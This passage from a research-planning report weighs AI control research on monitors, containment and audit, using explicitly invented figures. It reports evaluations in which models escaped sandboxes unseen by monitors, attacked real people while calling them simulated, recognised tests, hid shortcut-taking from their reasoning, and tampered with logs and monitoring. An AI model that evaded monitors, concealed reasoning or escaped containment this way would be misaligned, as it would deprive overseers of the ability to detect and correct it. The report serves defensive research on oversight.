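The ceiling tests measure importance. A perfect monitor and an unlimited audit budget each cut the baseline residual risk by 0.235, so the two areas are equally important. Suppose ten teams already work on monitors and two on cheaper audit, and that doubling the number of teams would achieve 40% of the possible reduction for monitors and 20% for audit. (All these figures are invented.) One more team on monitors would then cut the risk by about 0.235 × 0.4 / 10, or 0.009, and one more on audit would cut it by about 0.235 × 0.2 / 2, or 0.023. The extra team would achieve more on audit because audit is five times as neglected, which outweighs its being half as tractable.

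80,000 Hours says tractability is usually the hardest factor to score, because it requires a forecast while the others mostly describe the present. It also warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. A planner who compared "faster review of code changes", a narrow audit problem, with "monitoring" as a whole would therefore favour audit before estimating anything. Neglect is a good sign only if other people have neglected the area for bad reasons, and they may have tried it and given up.

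O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts to score research areas from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

*Expert scores for areas related to monitoring and containment, from O'Brien and colleagues*

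| Area | Importance | Tractability | Experts who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

The experts considered containment about as important as monitoring but much harder to advance with $10 million, whereas the worked example gave containment the better chance of success. The samples are far too small to show which is right, and the survey closed in March 2025, before the incidents that led laboratories to tighten containment. The respondents also chose which areas to score, so they may have favoured their own.

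The survey had no separate score for neglectedness, and a planner should be careful about adding one. The tractability question was about a fixed sum, $10 million, which achieves more in an area with little funding. The answers therefore reflect neglectedness to some extent, and multiplying by it would count it twice. A planner who has estimated p and q for a specific project would also count neglectedness twice by multiplying by it.

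Importance alone is a poor guide to which research will return the most for the effort. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which presents an agenda written with the research organisation RAND and others, lists shared foundations such as assessment protocols and incident response practices as the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. The most important priorities tend to need large institutions or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out.

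### Gan's model of safety knowledge

A planner who values research by its effect on one design treats each project as a single improvement. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) instead treats research as building a stock of knowledge that keeps protecting later models. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how a laboratory should divide its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Gan's model covers 18 months of rapid progress, from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything.

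The danger is a hazard, the chance per month that people permanently lose control of AI. Safety knowledge, S, multiplies this hazard by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves it. Each month of research adds

σ × [½ + ½√(s/s₀)]

where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, s₀ is its normal share of 5%, and σ is the productivity of safety research. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and might come from studying models already in use. The other half has square-root returns. Doubling the safety share therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and quadrupling it by half.

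Gan sets σ at 0.086 a month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same equations, calculates that a year of research at the normal share would multiply all later hazard by about 0.36. That would be a remarkable return, but it depends on a σ that Gan chose to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that stricter safety rules could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Treating those rules as a 12-month pause was Gan's own assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard.

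#### Which results depend on the assumed returns

The main choice is whether to take extra computing power for safety from customers or from capability research. This depends on how much of the laboratory's computing power customers could use once capability research is finished. In the baseline, the extra computing power should come from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of the laboratory's total, and from capability research as well if they could use less.

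This threshold depends heavily on the assumed returns. If nine-tenths of safety learning needed no dedicated computing power, the threshold would rise to 116%, so capability research should contribute no matter how much customers could use. Extra computing power would then add little knowledge, while slower capability research would allow more time for the learning that doesn't need it. Replacing the square root with an exponent of 0.2, which gives a much flatter curve, raises the threshold to 95%. Cutting σ to a tenth of its baseline value lowers it to 38.2%, but doubling σ raises it only to 65.2%.

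In the model, safety research also reduces risk more when it is done early, because the knowledge gained protects against more of the later danger. With a fixed limit on what customers lose, a constant increase in safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%, and an increase concentrated at the start cuts it to 51.0%. Later research could be better if research productivity grew fast enough. In the baseline, it would have to more than triple over the 18 months, and even that might not be enough. The case for starting early would also be weaker if knowledge lost its value for later models, which the baseline assumes does not happen.

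A planner can't use this model to rank monitors, containment and audit, because it combines all safety research into one stock. But Gan also shows how to work with an unknown productivity by calculating how high it would have to be. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety knowledge must reduce the hazard by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings. With all computing power devoted to safety, this takes 17.2 months at the assumed productivity. The deadline allows 30 months, so the goal is impossible if productivity is below 57% of the assumed value. A research planner can likewise calculate the productivity needed to meet a target for residual risk, then ask specialists whether the required progress is plausible.

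### Writing the allocation down

When planners can't agree on probabilities, they can look for an allocation that does tolerably well under several assumptions. One method is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is how far a choice falls short of the best choice under a given assumption.

Gan applies this method to 13 sets of assumptions about safety research, choosing a fixed division of computing power before knowing which set is correct. In the ten where safety research does not also make models more capable, the chosen division is at most 0.28 percentage points worse than the best alternative considered. When safety research does make models more capable, this shortfall, or regret, is up to 5.9 points in the main case. Learning whether safety research has this effect would remove that regret, but learning whether it is unproductive would not reduce it. A planner should therefore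 look for the uncertainty that would change the decision, even if another feels larger. Gan tested a limited range of productivities and did not account for the resources needed to learn the answer.

The same method works for the example design. Suppose the planner has two teams for a year and has two worries about the original estimates. Work on the monitor may be harder than expected, with a 25% chance of success instead of 40%. Or another laboratory may have an even chance of halving audit costs on its own.

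*Expected fall in residual risk from two teams, calculated from invented figures*

| Teams work on | Original estimates | Monitor is harder | Others may cut audit costs | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and monitor | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| Audit and containment | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Monitor and containment | 0.065 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.019 |

The planner would choose audit and monitor, which does best on the original estimates and whose largest regret is the smallest of any option. But the margin is small. If the pessimistic chance for the monitor were 20% instead of 25%, the largest regret for audit and monitor would rise to 0.013, and audit and containment would be the more cautious choice. The planner can minimise regret without saying how likely each assumption is, but must still decide which assumptions to include.

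A written record of the decision can fit on one page.

*A written allocation for two teams (invented figures)*

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Options | Raise δ from 2 to 2.5; halve the cost of a review; raise c from 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Setting | Audit budget of 2%; no loss of usefulness from any option |
| Gains | 0.087, 0.054 and 0.057, from the formula and not yet confirmed by reruns |
| Chances of success in a year | 40%, 80% and 60%, each give or take 20 points |
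| Chance that others succeed anyway | 0% to 50% for audit; assumed to be zero for the others |
| Decision | One team on audit costs and one on the monitor |
| Largest regret | 0.009, if the monitor is harder than expected |
| Move the monitor team to containment if | The monitor's chance of success falls below 36% |
| Move the audit team to containment if | The chance that others will halve audit costs rises above 30% |
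| Review date | Three months after the teams start |

The last three rows are the most useful because the planner can use them to decide what to look for. The monitor's estimated chance is only four points above the level at which containment would be the better use of that team, so the monitor team should start with a pilot to test whether the goal is realistic. The planner should decide in advance what result would count as discouraging, such as a δ still below 2.1 after three months, because a project is harder to abandon once a team is attached to it.

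The row for the setting helps the planner avoid a different mistake, which is relying on these estimates where their assumptions don't hold. If the operator turned out to review 0.01% of activity instead of 2%, containment would have by far the highest return, and the planner would need to start again. The planner would also need to start again if tighter containment stopped the agent from doing much of its legitimate work.

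The planner should also keep the record after the year ends and note which projects succeeded. One year's results are weak evidence of whether a 40% estimate was right. After several dozen projects, the planner could check whether about 40% of the projects given that chance succeeded, and adjust later forecasts to match.

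## Checking whether the ranking holds in deployment and for later models

The planner's allocation relies on gains calculated for current models in a test setting, but the research teams will finish a year later, and operators will use their results in real deployments with newer models. A test result transfers if it still holds under those conditions. Scores often transfer badly, but the ranking of improvements can still hold because many errors affect every improvement in the same way.

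### Errors that change the order and errors that don't

If later models made half as many harmful attempts, every improvement would prevent half as much harm. This would weaken the case for funding any safeguard, but the ranking would stay the same. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor. Harder monitoring could change the ranking, because it affects one component more than the others.

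Some errors in the inputs also cancel out when two options are compared. A better monitor and a larger audit budget both raise d, the share of attempts sent to audit, and each gain equals (1 − c)h times that rise, so an error in c scales both gains equally. If containment actually blocked 30% of attempts instead of 50%, the baseline residual risk would be 0.40 instead of 0.28, but both gains would grow by 40% and the monitor would still rank above the audit budget. The gain from tighter containment would stay at 0.057, so it would drop from second place to third.

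The order of returns per team-year changes just as easily.

*Returns per team-year if safeguards are weaker than in the test, calculated from invented gains and chances*

| Conditions in deployment | Residual risk | Monitor | Audit | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the test (δ = 2, c = 0.5) | 0.285 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.034 |
| Weaker containment (c = 0.3) | 0.399 | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
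| Weaker monitor (δ = 1) | 0.434 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.052 |
| Both weaker | 0.608 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.052 |

With weaker containment, the residual risk rises by 40%, but audit still ranks first. With a weaker monitor, containment moves from last place to first, because more of the attempts that get past containment succeed. This happens once δ falls below about 1.6, where the monitor catches about a third of attempts instead of 48%.

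The return on monitor research falls when the monitor is weaker, because most harmful attempts then score so far below the threshold that raising δ by 0.5 brings few of them above it. In this example, improving containment is a better response to a failing monitor than doing more monitor research.

### Unrealistic tasks

Test tasks can distort the score of one component without affecting the others. If the harmful acts in a test require tools that the ordinary work never uses, a monitor can flag any use of those tools and will perform much better in the test than it would in deployment. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the institute's research agenda, recommends test settings without this flaw and suggests building them from real AI use. A planner who relied on a flawed setting would overestimate δ and probably invest too little in containment.

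Outside evaluators can also underestimate a monitor. According to the model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber tasks during AISI's evaluations (quoted in The Stack). A monitor that reads reasoning would probably do worse with those gaps than inside a laboratory that has the full text.

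Short tests also miss rare failures. AISI lists as an open problem how to measure attacks that a model can carry out only with very low probability. Such an attack may not appear in a limited evaluation but probably would in a long deployment. For example, a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts has only a 24% chance of appearing in 270 attempts. A failure this rare adds little to the average residual risk, so it affects the ranking mainly if the harm is severe and one component could prevent it.

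### Models that suspect a test

In a pre-release test that AISI reported in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's own audits looked for signs inside the model that it had gone further, treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audits found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models.

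The post by cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour caused by its awareness of being tested. A planner would need that estimate. A model can notice every test and still behave consistently, a property the post calls evaluation invariance.

Evaluators disagree about how much it matters that models can recognise a test. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, which would probably help in deployment too, or they may have recognised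 the test, in which case the improvement might disappear in deployment.

A model's awareness that it is being evaluated casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the July evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In an earlier test of whether models would undermine safety research, AISI could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had changed the models' behaviour.

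Control evaluations are less affected by this problem than alignment evaluations because they don't need to find out whether an agent would choose to cause harm. But an agent that suspects it is being tested might still try less hard. If this lowered the success rate of all attempts equally, the evaluation would underestimate the residual risk, but the ranking would stay the same. The ranking is more likely to change when awareness affects one safeguard more than the others. For example, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching, which would affect a monitor that reads reasoning but would not affect a sandbox.

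Evaluators could check for this by repeating the comparison in settings that models find more and less suspicious. The residual risk will probably change, but the planner needs to know whether the order of the improvements changes too.

### What AISI found about monitorability

AISI published a forecast in May 2026 and measurements in December. The forecast, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), draws on a literature review, the team's own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and rates the likelihood and severity of each in the period before AI fully automates AI research. It concludes that oversight depends on features of current models that are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes.

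The most informative of these features is that models write out their reasoning in readable text, a signal that *Loss of Oversight* describes as under significant pressure. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight where harmful actions are obvious, but it is not enough. White-box methods, which examine a model's internal workings, are a promising fallback. Developers have begun to use simple versions in products, but advanced versions are not yet mature enough for most safety-critical uses.

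The December tests showed that some of this erosion had already happened. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the methods and figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI first measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had solved only those that would take about six. This ability limits monitors that read a model's reasoning, because they can't catch a plan the model never writes down.

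Outside researchers reached a similar result on a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly as low as eight minutes or as high as an hour. The range is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same project's earlier median forecast was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The change came years earlier than forecast, which is a reason not to assume that a safeguard will weaken gradually.

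AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were told to do this, the test doesn't show how often they would do it unprompted. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control their written reasoning, and concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, a conclusion that now looks out of date.

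Part of the apparent trend may come from researchers measuring things they had not measured before. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its reasoning better than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist. Planners should therefore be careful about extrapolating from a few recent models.

In a third test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. With the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model, code-named DERWENT, scored 32%. The Mythos 5.2 figure comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused. Counting refusals as harmless would lower the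 figure to about 16% of all episodes. Excluding them suits a control evaluation, which assumes that the model tries to escape. But the model may have refused some kinds of task more than others, which would make the comparison with earlier models less exact.

The 45% also combines containment and monitoring, because an attempt counts only if it gets out and raises no alarm. Containment might block 10% of attempts and the monitor catch half of the rest, or containment might block 40% and the monitor catch a quarter of the rest. Both give 45%. If every alarm stopped an attempt, raising the monitor's catch rate by ten percentage points would cut the risk by 9 points in the first case and 6 in the second. Raising the share that containment blocks by ten points would cut it by 5 points in the first case and 7.5 in the second. Monitoring would therefore rank higher in the first case and containment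 in the second, so a planner needs separate figures for the two safeguards.

### The case for and against more monitor research

The findings strengthen the case for monitor research if monitors would get worse without it. 凤凰网 reports that AISI saw no sign of the trends reversing on their own. The planner should compare a project's result with what would happen without the project, not with today's design. Suppose, in the invented example, that δ would slip from 2 to 1.5 as models improve, but a year of research keeps it at 2. The research then cuts residual risk by 0.085 compared with doing nothing, even though a test before and after would show no improvement.

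In the sandbox test, the monitor still detected almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken the company's monitoring, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

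However, a monitor that depends on readable reasoning may not stay useful for long. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in such monitors but warned that the opportunity to read models' reasoning might be fragile. The December results make this warning more important. If a monitor takes a year to build and the next generation of models writes down much less of its reasoning, most of the gain is lost. A weaker monitor also raises the return on containment, as the earlier table shows.

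The sandbox test suggests another reason to invest in containment. If tighter containment forces an agent to take more complex actions, and monitors catch those more easily, then tighter containment also makes the existing monitor more effective. If raising c from 0.5 to 0.6 in the invented example also raised the monitor's catch rate from 48% to 53%, residual risk would fall by 0.075 instead of 0.057. But the catch rate could fall if the attempts that still got past containment were mostly subtle.

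The evidence supports changing which monitor research gets funded more than it supports changing total spending on monitors. Improvements that work only while models write out their plans now look like riskier investments. White-box methods look better as a fallback, but they are immature, so their chance of success is harder to estimate. *Loss of Oversight* recommends investing in such emerging techniques while developers try to preserve the properties that current methods need.

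### A measure that improved for the wrong reason

Research on monitors also needs a measure that doesn't improve when the monitor gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for reward hacking during training. Reward hacking means getting a good grade without doing the task properly.

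In a passage that Cheng quotes, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61% during training. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the 61% is. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that this number rose by 26%, as the signs of shortcuts did, to 126 by the end. The number it never mentioned would have grown from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The frequency of the terms probably fell much further because the model also used fewer of them when it did mention a shortcut.

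If a monitor caught every shortcut the model mentions and no others, the penalty would have lowered its catch rate from 89% to 64%. A planner who looked only at the terms would miss this damage, think the penalty had made the model behave better, and might fund more research on penalties of this kind.

The evidence comes from one small training run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. Taking shortcuts is also different from trying to cause serious harm. But any count of alerts can fall either because there is less misbehaviour or because the monitor detects less of it. An operator who sees fewer alerts in deployment usually can't tell which has happened. Control evaluators can, because they know which attempts are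 harmful, so they should report the share caught.

### When the adversary changes route

A ranking can also fail because the agent responds to an improvement. In an invented example, an agent has two routes to causing harm, which succeed 30% and 25% of the time, and a research team cuts the first route's success rate to 10%. A test of that route alone would show an improvement of 20 percentage points.

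An agent that always takes the easier route succeeds 30% of the time before the improvement. Afterwards it switches to the other route and succeeds 25% of the time, so its success rate falls by only five points. For an agent that uses both routes equally, the average success rate falls by ten points, from 27.5% to 17.5%.

A different project might improve a monitor that covers both routes, and cut each success rate by a fifth, to 24% and 20%.

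*Fall in the agent's success rate, in percentage points (invented figures)*

| Improvement | Agent takes the easier route | Agent uses both equally |
|---|---|---|
| Cut one route from 30% to 10% | 5 | 10 |
| Cut both routes by a fifth | 6 | 5.5 |

The broad improvement is better against an agent that switches, but the narrow one is much better against an agent that doesn't. If a share s of attempts comes from agents that switch, the narrow improvement gains 10 − 5s points and the broad one gains 5.5 + 0.5s, so the broad one is ahead only when s is above about 82%. The planner only needs to judge whether s is likely to be above or below that threshold.

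Switching also makes it misleading to test narrow improvements one at a time. If the agent can switch, cutting only the second route from 25% to 10% doesn't lower its success rate, because it keeps using the first. Cutting only the first route to 10% lowers the rate by five points, because the agent switches to the second. A planner who saw only these separate results might fund neither project, although together they would lower the rate by 20 points, or two thirds.

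### When to improve the evaluation first

A planner who doubts that a ranking will transfer can fund research based on it anyway or first pay for a better evaluation. The choice depends on the value of information, meaning how much the new evaluation's results are likely to improve the funding decision.

Suppose a year of monitor work will cut residual risk by 0.07 if the test result transfers and by nothing if it doesn't, with an equal chance of each. A year of audit work is certain to cut it by 0.043. (These figures are also invented.) The calculation has three steps:

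1. Without more information, monitor work is worth 0.5 × 0.07, or 0.035, on average. The planner chooses audit and gets 0.043.
2. With perfect information, the planner chooses the monitor when the result transfers and audit when it doesn't. This is worth 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.043, or 0.0565.
3. The value of perfect information is the difference, 0.0135.

An audit team takes about a third of a year to achieve a cut of 0.0135, so the planner should give up at most that much audit work to learn the answer. The limit is lower if the same team must run the test and then do the research within one year. Assuming that the benefit of the research is proportional to the time left, the test is worth running only if it takes less than 24% of the year, or about twelve weeks.

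Real evaluations don't give perfect answers. The next table assumes that the test is equally reliable whether or not the result transfers.

*Value of an imperfect test, calculated from the invented figures*

| Chance that the test is right | Expected cut in residual risk | Value of the test | Equivalent audit work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.043 | 0 | None |
| 80% | 0.0495 | 0.0065 | 15% of a team-year |
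| 90% | 0.053 | 0.010 | 23% of a team-year |
| 100% | 0.0565 | 0.0135 | 31% of a team-year |

A test that is right 60% of the time would not change the planner's choice of audit here, because even after a favourable result, monitor work would be worth only 0.6 × 0.07, or 0.042. To be useful, the test must be right more than about 61% of the time. Running more attempts on the same tasks would reduce statistical error, but it would not help if the tasks were unrealistic or the models recognised them.

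The value of information also grows with the number of teams that depend on the answer. If ten teams faced the same choice and the returns to their work didn't diminish, a perfect answer would be worth about three team-years of audit work. A large funder or government institute can therefore justify an expensive evaluation that a single laboratory could not, especially if it publishes the result.

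A study must also finish before models change too much for its results to apply. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A six-month study of whether a monitor works on current models could be out of date by the time it ends. For a fast-changing safeguard, a quick test that evaluators can repeat on each new model is probably more useful than a slow, thorough one.

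A planner should sometimes start work even when a score is very uncertain. In the earlier choice between audit and containment, suppose there is an even chance that the next model will reduce the monitor's δ from 2 to 1. Averaging the returns in the first table gives 0.036 for audit and 0.043 for containment, so the planner would choose containment. Knowing in advance what will happen to δ would raise the expected return only to 0.048, a gain equivalent to about a tenth of a team-year of containment work. A better evaluation would be worthwhile if it took two or three weeks, but if it took three months, the planner should start the containment work now.

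## The objection that evaluations score designs, not research programmes

Even a ranking that transfers perfectly might be a poor guide to research, because a control evaluation tests existing designs and researchers create new ones. The residual risk of today's design also doesn't reflect other benefits a project may have, such as improving several safeguards at once, training people who go on to solve other problems, or leading to better evaluations.

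The bookkeeper's employer would face the same difficulty. The owner could repeat the test with the accountant to learn how much a lower payment limit or quicker invoice checks would help. But the results wouldn't lead the owner to have the warehouse confirm each delivery before the firm pays for it, because that safeguard isn't part of the arrangement being tested. If most progress in safety comes from new safeguards like this, a planner who follows the test results will keep refining existing ones and miss the larger gains.

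### Putting the missing benefits into the calculation

Ceiling tests partly answer the point about new designs. In the example design, whose inputs are invented, no improvement in auditor accuracy can cut residual risk by more than 0.024, however it is achieved. But this bound holds only within the modelled setting. A team that sets out to improve auditors might instead develop an entirely new safeguard, which the formula doesn't include.

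A planner can still work out how good the new safeguard would have to be. If it stopped a share x of the attempts that now succeed, R would fall from 0.285 to 0.285(1 − x). The safeguard would match the better monitor, which cuts R by 0.087, if x were about 31%. Specialists can judge whether any safeguard they have in mind could stop that share, but the calculation doesn't help anyone think of one.

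Benefits that spread across components are easier to handle if the planner counts everything a project improves. Suppose a project on explaining suspicious activity would raise the monitor's δ from 2 to 2.25 and auditors' accuracy from 90% to 95%. The monitor's improvement alone would cut R by 0.045, less than the 0.057 from tighter containment, but both improvements together would cut it by 0.059. A planner who counts only one component per project will underrate such work. Work that helps several designs will also be underrated if the planner counts only one of them. A sandbox may protect only the product it was built for, while a monitoring method might work for ten products, so the planner needs results from more than one design.

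An evaluation can't measure how much a project teaches the people who work on it, but this affects the ranking only if some projects teach more than others. In the earlier comparison, a year of audit work had an expected return of 0.043 and a year of monitor work 0.035. A planner who chooses the monitor because it trains better researchers is assuming that the extra training is worth at least 0.008, or about a fifth of what the audit team would achieve. That could well be true, since a good researcher's later work may matter far more than a first project, but stating the number lets other people challenge the assumption.

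Research on evaluations would score zero in the ranking, because a better test doesn't stop any attempts. Its benefit comes from improving later decisions. The planner can estimate that benefit as value of information, but only for decisions they already expect to make.

### Whether a score should guide research at all

Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argued that some safety research could use a shared score, much as other machine learning research does. Researchers who design model architectures, for example, largely agree on which number they want to improve, but alignment researchers mostly have no such number. Marks thinks this makes it hard to tell which research directions are succeeding and leaves the field dependent on a few influential people.

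The proposal concerns alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden goals or other worrying behaviour and is different from human audit. Marks's team at Anthropic had built AI agents to do this auditing. They gave the agents different sets of tools and measured which tools most increased their success rate. This is a marginal-improvement experiment on the products of research. A group that invents a new technique can give it to the agents as a tool and see whether they find more problems. Marks notes that researchers had evaluated several related techniques using a different custom test for each, which made them hard to compare.

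This answers part of the objection. An evaluation can score a research programme's output once there is a tool to test, but it doesn't help a planner who has to choose before the tool exists. In a footnote, Marks adds that AI control suits this approach much better than alignment does, because control researchers can describe their job as preventing harm in standard test settings.

Richard Ngo, commenting on Marks's post, disagreed strongly, arguing that great science comes from new ways of understanding a problem, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ways. He added that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to specify beforehand what it should solve. Predicting which open problems in biology the theory of evolution would settle, he wrote, would have been about as hard as coming up with the theory. He also thinks that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people.

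Marks agreed about bad metrics but said critics should judge the particular metric he was proposing on its merits. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a great way to show that an insight is real.

Ngo's argument is persuasive for research that aims to understand how AI systems think. It applies less well to the choice between monitors, containment and audit, because the aim there is to stop harmful attempts, and residual risk measures this fairly directly. Ngo describes work towards a known metric as engineering and says some people should be doing it, for example to improve cybersecurity. He adds that engineers won't get far without a firm scientific foundation, so a planner who funds only work that improves the score may eventually run out of ideas to engineer.

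Two other commenters raised problems that apply directly to control. Ryan Greenblatt's largest concern was that the test settings would differ too much from the cases of misalignment that worry him most. Fabien Roger expected any given auditing method to score close to 0% or 100% on a given test model. He thought researchers should look for cases where every existing method fails and for techniques that obviously help a lot, and that a tool that raises success from 50% to 60% matters much less. He suspected that success might consist of different tricks for different parts of the problem.

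If Roger is right about control too, a planner should divide residual risk by type of attempt as well as by component, because a ranking of monitors, containment and audit doesn't show how much stopping each type would reduce the risk. In the earlier invented example, crude attempts contributed 0.028 of the total residual risk of 0.37, and subtle ones contributed 0.342. A trick that stopped every crude attempt would therefore cut the risk by only 0.028, while one that stopped just a quarter of the subtle attempts would cut it by 0.086.

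#### Two uses of a metric

Another commenter, one of the researchers drawn to control early on, distinguished two uses for a metric. Researchers could use one now to direct their work, or later to improve their safeguards, once they are running systems that actually pose a risk. The commenter said that control's appeal lay mainly in the second use, and that its advantage over alignment was smaller in the first.

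This is an important concession from someone sympathetic to control, because a planner who ranks research projects by today's scores relies on the first use. The commenter concluded that present research should be some mixture of improving the techniques, using a stand-in for the future test, and improving the test itself so that it works well when people need it.

A reply asked why control should be better suited to the second use, and guessed that control evaluations mostly test what a model is capable of, so evaluators could rerun the same tests on each new generation with little adaptation. The evidence from 2026 only partly supports this. Evaluators can rerun a sandbox test fairly easily, but a newer model may recognise the test or write down less of its reasoning, and either could change what the result means.

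### What people learn by running the tests

The second use gives laboratories a reason to practise control evaluations even if today's scores are unreliable. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* describes what one researcher learned from working with Buck Shlegeris and AISI on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The researcher had thought of a control evaluation as a mechanical process that would take a team of testers and a set of safeguards and produce a reliable bound on risk. After working through the details, the researcher had little faith in any mechanical process, because evaluators must make so many judgement calls, starting with the choice of tasks.

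The exercise still changed the researcher's priorities. Understanding the holes in control better shows which are biggest and how to patch them. The researcher concluded, for example, that it is extremely important to limit communication between AI agents and divide up their work, which are both forms of containment. This conclusion about research priorities came from building the argument, not from a score. It is also one person's account, and the researcher concedes that the work took a long time and raised more questions than it answered. Redwood Research recommends that at least one person at every frontier company and relevant government institution do this kind of thinking or work closely with someone who does, but it does not recommend it for every safety engineer.

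Evaluations also take less work with practice. Marks estimated that his team needed 8 to 12 person-months to build one test model with a hidden goal, and guessed that he could now build another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3. About 30% of the original time probably went on developing a training technique, which he would not need to repeat. Even the smallest reduction these ranges allow, from 8 person-months to 3, would cut the work by more than half.

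Laboratories also find out where they have no safeguards. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reported that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. A control evaluation of the monitor alone could not have revealed this, because the evaluators would have run the monitor on every attempt.

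Monitoring coverage can matter a lot. Suppose monitors cover only half of an operator's AI activity, and both ordinary work and harmful attempts are split evenly between the monitored and unmonitored halves.

*Residual risk when monitors cover half of all activity, calculated from invented figures*

| Change | Attempts split evenly | All attempts in the unmonitored half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.392 | 0.500 |
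| Better monitor (δ = 2.5), same coverage | 0.349 | 0.500 |
| Present monitor, extended to all activity | 0.333 | 0.333 |

In the last row, the operator hires no more reviewers, so the audit budget covers 1% of everything instead of 2% of the monitored half. Extending the present monitor is still better than improving it. If all the attempts happened in the unmonitored half, a better monitor would catch none of them. Extending a monitor may also need little research. If so, the planner should ask the operator's engineers to do it and keep the research team for something harder.

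Outside evaluators have begun to test the systems that laboratories use. According to *ControlConf 2026*, a conference account on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, METR's David Rein spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, with substantial access to the company's staff and infrastructure. Such tests come closer to the second use of a metric than any simulated setting does.

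### How much safety research should go to control

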